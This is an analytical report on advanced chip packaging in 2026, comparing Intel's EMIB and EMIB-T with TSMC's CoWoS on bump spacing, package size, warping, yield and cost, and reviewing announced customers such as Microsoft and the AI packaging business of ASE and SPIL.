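The spacing of EMIB's finest bumps fell from 55 µm in the first generation to 45 µm in the second, making the connections denser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs*, and Intel is testing even smaller spacings. The table shows how much chip area the 2,048 data connections of one HBM4 stack would need at each spacing if the bumps formed a square grid. Power and control connections would need additional area.

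| Bump spacing | Status at Intel in mid-2026 | Bumps per mm² | Area for 2,048 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 µm | First-generation EMIB | 331 | 6.2 mm² |
| 45 µm | In production, in the Granite Rapids server processor | 494 | 4.1 mm² |
| 35 µm | Validated with two reticles of silicon | 816 | 2.5 mm² |
| 25 µm | In testing, with two chips of one reticle each | 1,600 | 1.3 mm² |

Intel does not appear to have combined its finest bump spacing with its largest package. *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) quotes the abstract of Intel's ECTC paper, which mentions a 25 µm spacing, a package more than 120 mm square and over nine reticles of silicon in one sentence. But Ahmad and colleagues report that the 25 µm sample carried only two reticles of silicon, and that Intel was aiming to certify the 35 µm spacing at 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. The nine-reticle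 product that Intel began making in December therefore probably uses the older 45 µm spacing. Going below 25 µm will be harder still, because each bump then holds so little solder that short circuits and missed connections become much more likely.

CoWoS-L, EMIB-T, FOEB and FOCoS-Bridge all send their densest signals through silicon, which allows finer wires than polymer, so wiring density gives no obvious reason to rule out any of them. HBM4 is harder to connect with plain FOCoS or CoWoS-R, because all their wiring is in polymer. At ECTC, the chip designer Marvell showed one way to do it. Marvell replaced the standard memory interface with its own, which uses 1,024 connections at 32 Gb/s, and so shortened the wires from 6.5 mm to 1.5 mm. Nine polymer layers with wires 2 µm wide could then carry 4.1 terabytes per second. This requires custom memory and a new processor design, so it doesn't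 help a customer whose chip is already finished and whose delivery is late.

How quickly overflow can move depends on how much redesign it requires, and the methods differ more in this respect. Intel says the vias in EMIB-T make it possible to convert designs from other packaging technologies, and the reason is probably that they carry power through the bridge. In a CoWoS package, current can come up from below even under the memory connections, so a designer can place supply bumps there. Over a bridge without vias, those bumps would have no direct path to the power below.

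Converting a CoWoS design to EMIB still takes work. A chip made for an interposer can have closely spaced bumps all over its underside, while EMIB works best with wide spacing except at the edges. The designer would probably have to change at least the top layers of the chip, design a new substrate and repeat the electrical and thermal checks. Much of that has to happen before TSMC finishes the wafers, so EMIB-T suits a customer that plans for it a generation ahead much better than one whose product is already waiting in TSMC's queue. FOEB should need fewer changes because its structure resembles CoWoS-L, though SPIL would still have to qualify each product on its own line.

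### Size, and who is ahead

At the December briefing, Intel said it had begun producing the first batches of a package about 120 by 120 mm, with nine reticles of silicon and more than 20 bridges. TSMC's largest CoWoS size in volume production is 5.5 reticles. The two figures are not directly comparable because, according to GeekRadar, TSMC counts the area of the interposer, while Intel counts the combined area of the processor and memory chips.

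The difference, if anything, makes Intel's figure more impressive. Chips placed side by side can't cover more area than the interposer beneath them, and in practice they leave gaps. So a CoWoS package with as much silicon as Intel's would need an interposer of more than nine reticles, assuming Intel counts each stack of memory chips once. The full outline of the Intel package is 14,400 mm², or nearly 17 reticles.

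Intel compared the new package with packages of about 80 by 80 mm, which have 12 bridges and less than half the area. The largest version of Intel's own Granite Rapids processor is a fairer baseline. Its package measures 70 by 105 mm, so Intel already has production experience at about half the new size, though without HBM in the package.

*英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产* ("Intel says it has certified HBM from the three big makers and begun production of a nine-reticle package") (李, 2026) adds details of Intel's longer-term plans, which the table lists alongside TSMC's.

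| Company | Size | Stage | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 5.5 reticles of interposer | Volume production | August 2026 | TrendForce |
| TSMC | 9 and 14 reticles of interposer | Development | October 2026 | 张 |
| TSMC | More than 14 reticles of interposer | Planned | By 2029 | TrendForce |
| Intel | 9 reticles of silicon, 120 × 120 mm | First batches; volume ramp planned for 2027 | December 2026 | 권 |
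| Intel | More than 12 reticles of silicon | Planned | By 2028 | 권 |
| Intel | More than 40 reticles of silicon, about 240 × 240 mm | Research | No date | 李 |

According to another TrendForce article, which cites the technology site Wccftech, TSMC's 14-reticle size will arrive in 2028 with room for up to 20 HBM stacks, while Intel's 120 mm package will hold up to 12 stacks and four large processor chips. If both companies keep to their plans, neither will have an overwhelming lead in size at the end of the decade. Intel's best chance of an advantage is in 2027, before TSMC's larger sizes reach volume production and when customers short of CoWoS will most want an alternative.

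On TSMC's October call, C.C. Wei said the company was producing five-reticle packages in volume and that he believed nobody else could yet do so, according to 张. In December, Lee said Intel was the only company to have started producing a nine-reticle package. Both statements can be right, because Wei was talking about packages that TSMC makes in quantity, with yields its customers are happy with, and Lee about the first batches of one customer's design, which Intel does not plan to make in volume until 2027.

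First batches are stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because a customer has finished a design and sent it for manufacture, which takes a lot of money and engineers' time. Intel also said it had supplied customers with more than 20 test packages during 2026. Its figure of over 150 million units shipped is little evidence of whether a 120 mm package can be made well, because it combines older EMIB with Foveros, a separate family of packaging methods.

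### Warping

Chips and substrates expand by different amounts when an oven heats them to melt the solder between them. This can bend the package, causing some solder bumps to miss their pads. The edges of larger packages move further.

All these methods use a substrate, usually organic, so they all have this problem, but they differ in which joints are at risk. CoWoS-L, FOCoS and FOEB make their fine joints between the chips and an interposer, then attach the interposer to the substrate with larger, more widely spaced bumps. EMIB makes its fine joints directly on the substrate, which saves an assembly stage but requires a large organic substrate to be extremely flat and accurate.

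Lee said the main difficulties include warping, the reliability of the fine bumps, and predicting how much the insulating layers shrink as the substrate maker adds them. If the layers shrank by 0.05% more than predicted across 120 mm, the edge-to-edge error would be 60 µm, more than the distance between neighbouring bumps spaced 45 µm apart.

Warpage is far from solved at the largest size. Ahmad and colleagues saw that a 240 by 240 mm test package at Intel's ECTC booth was severely warped. It was a research sample with four times the area of the December product, so it is a poor guide to how that product will perform. It is still a good reason to give the last row of Intel's roadmap little weight for now.

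Intel's long-term plan to limit warping is to replace the substrate's organic core with glass, which stays flat and stable during processing. A polymer interposer flexes slightly, so it tolerates warping better than a silicon one. This is partly why TSMC chose CoWoS-R, which uses a polymer interposer, for a liquid-cooling experiment presented at ECTC. The polymer wiring in ASE's FOCoS and SPIL's FOEB should provide some of the same benefit.

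### Two kinds of yield

Reports on EMIB-T in 2026 gave two yield figures, near 90% and near 50%, for different stages of production.

| Date | What the figure covers | Yield | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | Intel's EMIB | 90% | An analyst, in the press |
| 3 August 2026 | Intel's EMIB-T | 90% | Press report |
| 19 August 2026 | Assembly of EMIB-T packages | Approaching 90% | Press report |
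| 19 August 2026 | EMIB-T substrates under development at Unimicron | About 50%, as an initial target | Press report |
| August 2026 | TSMC's 5.5-reticle CoWoS | Above 98%, up to 99% for some products | TSMC, at an industry conference |
| 4 December 2026 | Intel's nine-reticle package | Above the year-end target, no figure given | Intel, at its briefing |

The higher figure, 90%, is for assembly. On 30 April, *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* (Mujtaba) relayed an analyst's claim about EMIB in general. On 3 August, *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) gave 90% for EMIB-T specifically, and on 19 August TrendForce cited Wccftech for EMIB-T package yields "approaching 90%". These may be three versions of one estimate. Intel's older and simpler bridges could well reach 90% before EMIB-T did, and a yield for a mid-sized package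 would not carry over to one 120 mm square.

The lower figure, about 50%, was an initial target for substrate yield. The same TrendForce article cited the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ, which reported that Unimicron, a substrate maker working on EMIB, was trying to raise its yield to that level.

A failed assembly is more expensive than a failed substrate because it can also destroy the processors and memory. If a package contains $10,000 of these chips and a failed assembly destroys them all, each good package uses $11,111 of chips at a 90% yield and $10,204 at 98%, the yield TSMC reports for its 5.5-reticle packages. The difference is $907 per good package, or about $91 million for every 100,000.

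Suppose, again for illustration, that a substrate costs $500 to make. If half of them fail and the maker catches every bad one before assembly, a good substrate costs $1,000. The extra $500 is less than half the $1,111 lost at a 90% assembly yield, even though the substrate yield is much lower. This depends on good inspection, because if 2% of the substrates that passed had a hidden fault, they would destroy another $204 of chips for each good package.

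Bad substrates mainly reduce output. A maker with a 50% yield ships half of what its machines could produce, so customers who turned to Intel because CoWoS was full would have to wait again. Larger packages reduce output further because fewer substrates fit on a panel. A 240 mm square is a quarter of a standard panel, so a whole panel holds about 36 substrates of 80 mm but only 16 of 120 mm, of which eight would be good at a 50% yield.

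Each extra bridge also adds another possible point of failure. If each bridge had an independent 99% chance of working, 89% of substrates with 12 bridges would be good, compared with 82% of those with 20 and 13% of those with the 200 that Intel foresees for its 240 mm package. With 200 bridges, each would need a 99.9% chance of working for 82% of substrates to be good.

In December Intel said that yield was running above its target for the end of the year and that it saw no reliability obstacles. 권 understood Lee to mean the yield of substrates, while 李 reported it as the yield of the product, which could include assembly. Neither account gives a percentage, and 李 notes that Intel disclosed none for the nine-reticle package. Unimicron's 50% can't be used instead, since it was one supplier's starting goal and Intel's own target may have been quite different. The statement is mildly good news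 for Intel's customers, but they can't calculate a price or a delivery date from it. TSMC's yield claim also comes from the company itself, but it gives a figure, more than 98%, and covers several customers' products in volume production.

### Cost

Intel argues that small bridges cost less than a large interposer. Its *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* presents EMIB-T as a way to avoid "large, costly-to-manufacture interposers". Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) attributes competitors' opening to the expense, yield risk and high scrap costs of CoWoS's silicon interposers.

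Bridges use much less silicon than a solid silicon interposer. One of Intel's test bridges measures 3 by 18 mm. Twenty of that size total 1,080 mm², about a seventh of the area of a nine-reticle interposer. By area alone, one wafer could supply bridges for about 65 packages with twenty each, or at most nine of the interposers.

But this is mainly an argument against CoWoS-S, since CoWoS-L also needs only small bridges. Compared with CoWoS-L, EMIB-T eliminates the polymer interposer and the step of attaching chips to it, but needs a substrate that is harder to make. Its bridges also cost more per square millimetre than earlier ones because they now contain vias, capacitors and additional metal layers. FOEB has much the same parts as CoWoS-L, so it offers no such saving. If SPIL charges less than TSMC, the reason will be its margins or its running costs.

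TrendForce accepts that EMIB could cost less than CoWoS if their yields were comparable, but the reported yields are not. In the example above, Intel's packaging would have to be $907 cheaper than TSMC's to make up for the chips lost in assembly. With $20,000 of chips in the package, the difference would have to be $1,814. EMIB-T's cost advantage is therefore weakest for the most expensive accelerators, unless Intel raises its yield or agrees to pay for the chips it ruins.

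## Customers and production that Intel has announced

On 18 November 2026 Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for its own chips. Those chips are for Azure, its cloud computing business. Microsoft (2026) and Intel (2026) both published the announcement. Because the customer has confirmed it, the announcement is firmer evidence than anything analysts or suppliers have reported about Intel's packaging orders, but it gives very little detail on how much work Intel will get.

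### What Microsoft agreed to

Intel and Microsoft described a long-term agreement covering selected parts of Azure's infrastructure. According to 新浪网's *英特尔和微软深化合作，携手打造差异化的Azure基础设施* (2026) ("Intel and Microsoft deepen cooperation to build differentiated Azure infrastructure"), the agreement also confirms that Intel will supply its Xeon server processors for several years, including the next generation, Diamond Rapids. The companies will also work together on memory, data compression and encryption.

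Intel has confirmed capacity for the Xeons over several years, but for EMIB the companies say only that Microsoft will use it. The contract may include a minimum order or a reserved production line, but outsiders cannot assume that it does. 东方财富网's *微软扩大与英特尔合作 自研AI芯片首度引入EMIB封装* (2026) ("Microsoft expands cooperation with Intel, its own AI chips to use EMIB for the first time"), a report from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, noted that the companies disclosed no contract value, purchase volume or contribution to revenue. Even a total value would be hard to interpret, because part of it would pay for Xeons, which are Intel's own products and whose sales do not relieve the CoWoS shortage.

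The performance figures in the announcement come from the companies' own tests of features that work with Xeon processors, and they do not measure EMIB. *Microsoft and Intel to co-design faster Azure cloud servers for AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reports gains of up to 2.3 times on memory-heavy virtual machines and up to 2.5 times on database backups.

### Which chips, and whose wafers

Much of the press coverage says Microsoft will use EMIB for its AI chips. The companies' own phrase, as Nkosi gives it, is "Azure first-party silicon", which is broader because Microsoft designs a server CPU called Cobalt as well as the Maia series of AI accelerators. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology* reports that Intel will package the next generations of both, with EMIB-T for at least some of the work. TechPowerUp may be inferring these details, since 新浪网's summary of the announcement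 mentions neither chip and refers only to EMIB.

The choice of chip affects how much the agreement eases the shortage. An accelerator with HBM needs CoWoS or something like it, so each Maia that Intel packages could mean one fewer in TSMC's queue. A Cobalt CPU might never have needed CoWoS.

Whichever chip it is, Intel probably won't package it in quantity for some time. Microsoft had launched its newest accelerator, Maia 300, only five weeks before the agreement (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*). Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel Foundry, said in the announcement that EMIB would help "scale future generations of Azure infrastructure". A successor to Maia 300 fits that description better than Maia 300 does, and using a successor would also give Microsoft time to design the chip for EMIB from the start.

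TSMC makes Maia 300's main processor with its 2-nanometre process, according to *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* (Chang, 2026). If Microsoft keeps TSMC as its foundry for the next Maia, TSMC will lose the packaging revenue but keep the wafer sale. Microsoft's choice of foundry isn't certain, because it said in February 2024 that it planned to make an unspecified chip with Intel's 18A process. But a packaging agreement is not evidence that Microsoft is moving Maia's wafer production to Intel.

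Microsoft may have had a technical reason to look beyond its existing packaging. 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) ("Microsoft and Intel reach long-term cooperation, Azure's own chips to use EMIB") reports that Maia 100 and Maia 200 both used CoWoS-S. AI generated that article from other sources, so this detail may be unreliable. If it is right, Microsoft would have to redesign the package for a much larger Maia even if it stayed with TSMC, because the chip would exceed the size limit of CoWoS-S. Moving to Intel would then take less extra work than it would for a customer already using CoWoS-L.

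For the same reason, it is unclear whether the agreement counts as overflow. Chandrasekaran spoke of flexibility, manufacturing scale, performance and cost, and Saurabh Dighe, who heads system design for Azure, spoke of growing demand for cloud and AI computing. Neither said in these remarks that Microsoft had failed to get enough CoWoS, and 金融界 notes that the companies did not say whether any existing packaging orders would move. Microsoft may have wanted a second supplier for future chips even if TSMC had enough capacity.

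### Amazon Web Services and Cisco

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the network equipment maker Cisco are also Intel Foundry customers, according to 권's report of Intel's press briefing on 4 December. Foundry customers can buy wafers, packaging or both, so this doesn't mean that Intel is packaging either company's AI chips.

AWS has bought, or agreed to buy, both packaging and chip manufacturing from Intel. In July 2021 Intel named AWS as the first customer for packaging sold as a foundry service, but did not name a product. In September 2024 the two companies announced that Intel would make a custom Xeon 6 processor for AWS, as well as an "AI fabric" chip on the 18A process, which carries data between processors and is not itself an accelerator. The 2024 announcement therefore covered chips that Intel would manufacture, not accelerators that TSMC had made but could not package.

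Microsoft's claim to be first is consistent with the 2021 announcement, because Intel was then referring to packaging services in general, while Microsoft has committed specifically to EMIB.

Less is public about Cisco's purchases, and 권 does not describe them. Cisco designs its own network chips, but Morgan Stanley estimates that Cisco and Xilinx together account for only about 1% of CoWoS demand in 2026. Even if Cisco gave Intel all of its CoWoS-type work, TSMC's queue would shrink only slightly.

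### From test packages to volume production

Intel's public statements about its packaging business in the second half of 2026 range from a forecast to work already on the production line.

| Occasion | Statement | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter results call | Intel will ramp up EMIB-T for customers' 2027 products | Forecast |
| 18 November | Microsoft will use EMIB for its Azure chips | Signed agreement, with no public volume or value |
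| 4 December | The first EMIB-T customer has finished its design, and Intel is making the first batches | Early production |
| 4 December | Intel supplied customers with more than 20 test chips during 2026 | Completed development work |
| 4 December | Intel will spend about $2.7 billion on equipment at Penang, Malaysia, over two years | Spending plan |

Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, made the forecast on the second-quarter call. By December the first customer was roughly on schedule for a 2027 product. With a finished design and early batches, Intel and the customer can find faults, test the packages over time and improve yields before they commit to large volumes. A problem could still force a redesign and delay the product, though Intel has kept to the schedule so far.

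Tan had spoken of several customers' products, but in December Intel described one customer as having reached this stage. Other customers will have to finish their designs fairly soon if they want large deliveries before the end of 2027.

권 does not name that first customer. It could be a company that never announced its packaging supplier, rather than Microsoft, which had announced its agreement only two weeks earlier. Chandrasekaran's reference to future generations also fits a chip at an earlier stage of development.

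The test chips show that interest extends beyond one customer's product. Mark Gardner, who is responsible for developing Intel's packaging business, said at the briefing that there were more than 20. One customer may order several versions to compare sizes, bump spacings or suppliers' memory, so 20 test chips could come from 20 companies or from five. Some of those companies will probably stay with TSMC. A test costs far less than a production order, and a customer can use a good result from Intel when it negotiates with TSMC.

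Seok-Hee Lee, who is now responsible for getting EMIB-T into volume production, joined Intel only in June, at Tan's request. At SK hynix he led the development of two generations of HBM. That experience is useful because Intel has to persuade customers to trust it with scarce memory, but it doesn't shorten the time an individual product needs for testing.

### Penang and New Mexico

Intel's main expansion is in Penang. Kwon (권) reports that construction of the advanced packaging plant there was 99% complete by early December. A new back-end plant, PG18, began initial operation during 2026, and Intel plans to open it formally in January 2027.

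Bonding, inspection and test equipment determine how many packages a plant can make, so a nearly finished building is a poor guide to output. Intel plans to spend the $2.7 billion on such equipment and on automation, starting in 2027. If Intel waits as long for tools as Chen reported for TSMC, a machine ordered in January 2027 will arrive between August and October and then need to be installed and tested. Much of the planned spending would therefore raise output in 2028. For most of 2027, Intel would depend on machines it already had or had ordered earlier.

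Spread evenly, the Penang budget is $1.35 billion a year, or between 11 and 23% of the $6–12.8 billion that TSMC budgeted for packaging and related items in 2026. The comparison is rough because TSMC's category includes more kinds of spending and Intel's figure covers only one site. Still, it suggests that Intel is preparing for a substantial business, though one much smaller than TSMC's.

Intel may use some of the Penang equipment for its own processors, which also need advanced packaging. It can switch a production line between its own products and those of outside customers if they are similar enough. This gives Intel some protection if an outside customer cancels, but outside customers may have to compete with Intel's own products for capacity when both are selling well.

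Intel's main American site for this work is in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. It opened Fab 9 there in January 2024 as part of a $3.5 billion investment in advanced packaging, including Foveros. Customers that want packaging done in the United States can therefore choose a plant that has been open for almost three years. Fab 9 opened long before the orders that Intel announced in 2026, so the investment can't all have been a response to them.

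### Contracts, backlog and revenue

The value of a signed agreement, the backlog and the booked revenue can differ greatly. Suppose a customer signs a five-year agreement with Intel and places a firm order for 100,000 packages at $1,000 each. Intel's backlog is then $100 million. If it completes 10,000 packages in the first year, it books about $10 million of revenue and the backlog falls to $90 million. Packages the customer only expects to order later belong in a forecast. If the customer pays $20 million in advance to reserve machines, Intel receives the cash immediately but earns the revenue only as it does the work.

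Microsoft's long-term agreement may include firm orders, which could amount to a large backlog, or it may only set the terms for later orders, in which case there is no backlog. The first EMIB-T customer has probably placed at least a small order, since Intel is already making that customer's packages.

None of these announcements includes Intel's 2026 packaging revenue from outside customers. EMIB-T is unlikely to have contributed much, since Intel would have earned comparatively little from test chips and first batches. Older forms of EMIB and Foveros could have brought in more, because Intel has made both in volume for years.

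Intel Foundry's total revenue is a poor substitute for the missing figure because most of it comes from making and packaging Intel's own processors, for which one part of the company pays another. Revenue from outside customers is a better guide, but it combines wafers with packaging, and Intel's sale of a majority stake in Altera in September 2025 complicates comparisons with earlier years. 金融界 lists Altera's programmable chips among the established uses of EMIB, and work that Intel used to do for its own subsidiary should now count as outside revenue. Intel could therefore report higher outside revenue in 2026 without having won any work from TSMC's customers.

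Packaging revenue also looks small beside the value of the accelerators involved. The customer would normally pay separately for TSMC's wafers and for the HBM, so Intel would charge only for the package and its assembly. At the illustrative price of $1,000, Intel would have to make a million packages to bring in $1 billion in revenue. If each package needed a nine-reticle interposer at TSMC, making a million there would take about 200,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly a sixth of what TSMC could process in 2026 if it expands capacity steadily. Packaging could therefore noticeably affect the supply of AI chips even if it brought in only a very small part of Intel's revenue.

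## What ASE, UMC, Amkor and other suppliers have reported

ASE has told investors more about its AI packaging business than Intel has. It groups its most advanced packaging and the related testing under the name LEAP. Statementdog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of ASE's fourth-quarter 2025 results call, puts LEAP revenue at $600 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025. At the time of the call, ASE was aiming for $3.2 billion in 2026.

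It has since raised that target three times. On the second-quarter call, on 30 July, finance chief Joseph Tung raised the forecast from $3.5 billion to about $3.7 billion. He also said ASE aimed to double LEAP revenue in 2027, according to Statementdog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan recalled that the earlier plan for 2027 had been an increase of about $1.9 billion, so ASE's target for that year rose from roughly $5.4 billion to $7.4 billion in one quarter. Tien Wu, the chief operating officer, said ASE could now see which buildings and machines it would have but was uncertain whether it could get them running on time. He said demand was not the concern. In late November, SETN's *台積電產能塞爆！「這封測大廠」狂吃CoWoS轉單紅利 目標價上看800元* (2026) ("TSMC is full, and this packaging giant is feasting on diverted CoWoS orders") gave ASE's latest figures as more than $4 billion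 for 2026 and possibly $8 billion for 2027.

ASE's total revenue is a much worse guide. It reached NT$244.16 billion in the third quarter, 44.8% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *ASE Technology Q3 Revenue Rises 44.8% as Packaging Accounts for About Half* (2026). But that total includes ASE's business assembling circuit boards and modules for electronics companies, which in 2026 was passing the cost of expensive memory on to its customers. ASE's July forecast implied that group revenue would rise by about NT$41 billion from the second quarter to the third. This business accounted for about NT$26 billion of that, largely because of component prices.

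Packaging and testing alone grew 36% in the second quarter, and ASE expected 35% for the year. LEAP was 13% of this business in 2025, so the whole business had revenue of about $12.3 billion. Growth of 35% would add $4.3 billion, including $2.1 billion from LEAP. The rest would come from older kinds of packaging and testing, for industrial, power, connectivity and storage chips. Even wire bonding, which connects a chip to its package with fine metal wires, grew faster than ASE had expected. AI data centres also need many of these ordinary chips, but packaging them does not shorten TSMC's CoWoS queue.

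### The steps that TSMC passes on

LEAP mainly covers the on-substrate step of CoWoS, complete CoWoS-type packaging, and testing. Tung expected complete packaging, which ASE calls "full process", to bring in about $300 million in 2026. That leaves about $3.4 billion for the rest of LEAP.

ASE doesn't disclose how much of this TSMC pays for. In Statementdog's transcript, Tung says stronger forecasts were coming from customers and from "our foundry partner", which in a discussion of CoWoS almost certainly means TSMC. So TSMC is sending ASE work and asking for more. But the $3.4 billion is only an upper limit on subcontracting, because chip designers presumably order some of the testing themselves, and LEAP includes a smaller amount of work on communications chips.

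Most of the ASE group's CoWoS business seems to be at SPIL. SPIL earned NT$20.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *日月光投控成長加速中 旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後共同貴人* ("ASE's growth is accelerating, with one benefactor behind SPIL's CoWoS and optical packaging"), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk (李, 2026). The group's net income in the same period was about NT$35 billion, so SPIL earned almost three-fifths of it if the two figures are comparable.

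SPIL had tried to enter this market long before the shortage. Ma Kuang-hua, a former SPIL research executive who now works at Unimicron, recalled in the same article that by 2017 SPIL could make a 2.5D package, including the interposer. But it could process only a few hundred wafers a month, so Nvidia and AMD went elsewhere. SPIL got its chance after 2023, when TSMC ran short of capacity. According to an unnamed analyst, Nvidia then asked for the on-substrate step to go to SPIL and Amkor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, flew to Taiwan in January 2025 for the opening of a SPIL plant built for this expansion.

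The arrangement in this account resembles both subcontracting, where TSMC pays the outside packager, and work that the chip designer orders, because Nvidia seems to have chosen the packagers even if TSMC kept the contract. Another analyst, Chai Huan-hsin, told 李 that SPIL pays TSMC royalties because CoWoS is TSMC's patented technology. A subcontractor wouldn't normally pay its customer for permission to do that customer's work, so the royalties, if they exist, suggest that SPIL bills Nvidia directly for some of the work. Neither analyst's claim comes from a company, and the arrangement may differ between products.

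Chai also argued that royalties and the relative ease of the on-substrate step limit how far SPIL's margins can rise. ASE's results show little sign of a limit yet. Its gross margin in packaging and testing was 27.3% in the second quarter, 5.4 percentage points higher than a year before. Tung attributed the rise partly to fuller factories and partly to the growing share of LEAP, the kind of work that lowers TSMC's average margin. He expected ASE's margin to pass 30%, which the company had treated as a ceiling for years, in the fourth quarter. By early November, SETN's *LEAP放量吞CPU大單 ！「這封測大廠」毛利率衝破30% 目標價喊上1050元* (2026) ("LEAP takes off on big CPU orders as this packager's margin breaks 30%") reported that it had. *ASE expects packaging and testing margins to stay above 30%* (Han, 2026) reported that ASE expected this to continue in 2027.

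Higher prices may account for part of this. Charlie Chan, an analyst on the July call, said ASE's customers were complaining of steep price increases in the second half of the year. Tung didn't confirm the increases, but he described the pricing environment as very friendly and said ASE could pass on its higher costs. So LEAP revenue has probably grown faster than the number of packages.

Chan also asked how on-substrate work could double in 2027, as planned, when investors expected Nvidia to grow by 50% and TSMC to expand CoWoS by 70%. On those figures, ASE would have to take about 18% more of the work on each TSMC wafer, or charge more for it. Tung replied that he had meant packaging in general, which also includes complete packages, new kinds of package and additional steps that ASE was taking on. Those steps could include the chip-on-wafer work that TSMC has reportedly decided to subcontract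 more widely, though Tung didn't say so.

Wu said some packaging has to stay with the foundry, either because nobody else has access to its newest wafers or because the design involves closely guarded intellectual property. The foundry decides which work falls into that category, he said, and the rest is open to cooperation. ASE's subcontracted business therefore depends partly on how much work TSMC chooses to keep. Hariharan suggested on the same call that TSMC was leaving older forms of CoWoS to ASE as it concentrated on newer methods, which would make the arrangement more durable than a response to a temporary shortage.

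### Complete packages for chip designers

The $300 million that ASE expects from complete packaging is about 8% of its LEAP revenue and less than 2% of its packaging and testing revenue in 2026. That is very little compared with the capacity that equipment makers expect ASE to have. In December 2025 TrendForce, citing Commercial Times, reported their forecast that ASE's CoWoS capacity would reach 20,000–25,000 wafers per month "by year-end", more than triple its output at the time. This must mean the end of 2026, because ASE could hardly have tripled its capacity in three weeks.

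By a rough calculation, the two figures are far apart. If ASE's capacity rose steadily from 7,000 to 22,500 wafers per month, it could process about 177,000 wafers during the year. $300 million would then be about $1,700 per wafer, or $68 per processor at 25 processors per wafer. That seems far too little for attaching the chips to a wiring layer and mounting them on a large substrate. Morgan Stanley forecasts 50,000 wafers in 2026 for AMD's Venice processor. If ASE and SPIL packaged all of those and nothing else, they would earn $6,000 per wafer, or $240 per processor, which is more believable. The price would be higher if Amkor did part of the work.

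On that basis, ASE and SPIL probably did complete packaging on an average of no more than about 4,000 wafers per month in 2026. The equipment makers could still be right about capacity, because many of the machines may have started up late in the year and some may be waiting for customers to approve them. The forecast may also count wafers on which ASE does only the on-substrate step, which TSMC's own capacity figures already include.

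Chan described the end customer for ASE's complete packaging as a maker of x86 CPUs, the type of processor that AMD and Intel sell. ASE did not name the customer, but AMD is the obvious candidate, given what analysts expect of Venice. Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether accelerators would also bring good volumes in 2027, and Wu answered that ASE's clients included makers of GPUs, CPUs and custom chips. He wanted to see yields and how the finished systems performed before saying more, and expected to give a breakdown in about two quarters.

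Server CPUs without HBM are a sensible place for a packager to start, because failed assemblies waste less money while it learns. SETN describes a similar division across the industry, in which TSMC keeps its CoWoS lines for accelerators while server CPU orders go to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. Such orders can help accelerator supply if TSMC would otherwise have packaged the CPUs itself.

Chan estimated that ASE's complete packaging would triple in 2027. That would make it worth about $900 million, or 12% of the $7.4 billion that ASE was then aiming for. Tung predicted only "pretty substantial growth". Even by Chan's estimate, ASE would earn most of its LEAP revenue from testing and from single steps in packages that TSMC begins.

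### Twenty building projects at once

ASE's spending suggests that it expects the work to last. Wang (2026), in *ASE lifts 2026 capex to record US$10.5 billion*, reported in July that the company had raised its capital budget from $8.5 billion to $10.5 billion, the second increase of the year. CNA's *日月光資本支出估105億美元 先進封測營收明年再翻倍* (2026) ("ASE's capital spending put at $10.5 billion, advanced packaging revenue to double again next year") attributes the increase to strong demand for LEAP and says half of it will go to buildings and half to equipment.

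ASE's full budget is $4 billion for buildings and $6.5 billion for equipment. Tung said 70% of the equipment money, or about $4.6 billion, was for leading-edge work. By comparison, Intel plans to spend $2.7 billion in Penang over two years. ASE also has to equip several kinds of factory at once, since 40% of its equipment spending goes to testing.

Much of ASE's 2026 spending can't have produced revenue that year. The company had spent only $4.1 billion by the end of June, which left $6.4 billion for the second half. It had 13 new buildings under construction and was converting seven or eight factories it had bought. Tung expected these projects to meet ASE's needs into 2028 and perhaps part of 2029, so some of the floor space will presumably stay empty for a while.

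ASE's existing lines had little room for more work. Its factories ran at 80 to 85% of capacity in the second quarter, but investor relations chief Ken Hsiang said most of the rest was equipment still coming into service. In the short term, ASE could grow only as fast as it could install machines and finish buildings.

If customers have overstated their needs, the expansion will leave ASE with debt and idle production lines. ASE spent about $2.4 billion on equipment and facilities in the second quarter and earned about $1.45 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Tung acknowledged that cash flow would remain negative for some time, but said ASE had a healthy balance sheet and several cheap sources of funds. A company's willingness to borrow for new factories is better evidence of demand than a forecast that commits no money, but ASE's managers rely on some of the same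 customers' forecasts as everyone else.

ASE could start production of panel-based packaging before TSMC. Wu said in Statementdog's transcript that a fully automated line for 310 by 310 mm panels would start production by the first quarter of 2027. TSMC's CoPoS uses panels of the same size, but TrendForce expects it to reach only pilot production that year. Wu called the two companies' methods complementary, with similar package sizes and line widths and the same customers. He also said customers would choose partly on speed of execution, which sounds more like competition. He did not give the line's volume or name a product.

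### Why Wu welcomes EMIB

On the July call, Chan asked Wu about ASE's involvement with Intel's EMIB. Wu said it was always possible that EMIB would threaten CoWoS. He said he had seen about a thousand package designs in 40 years, of which perhaps 20 would last. But he added, "It's not like a zero-sum game", and said he would welcome any method that could relieve the bottleneck with the same yield. ASE was already working with customers on alternatives, including EMIB, although its priority was still to expand CoWoS.

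His argument is that ASE, as a packager, has no conflict with foundries or substrate makers. ASE can assemble EMIB packages on another company's substrates, so it can do some of the work if EMIB grows.

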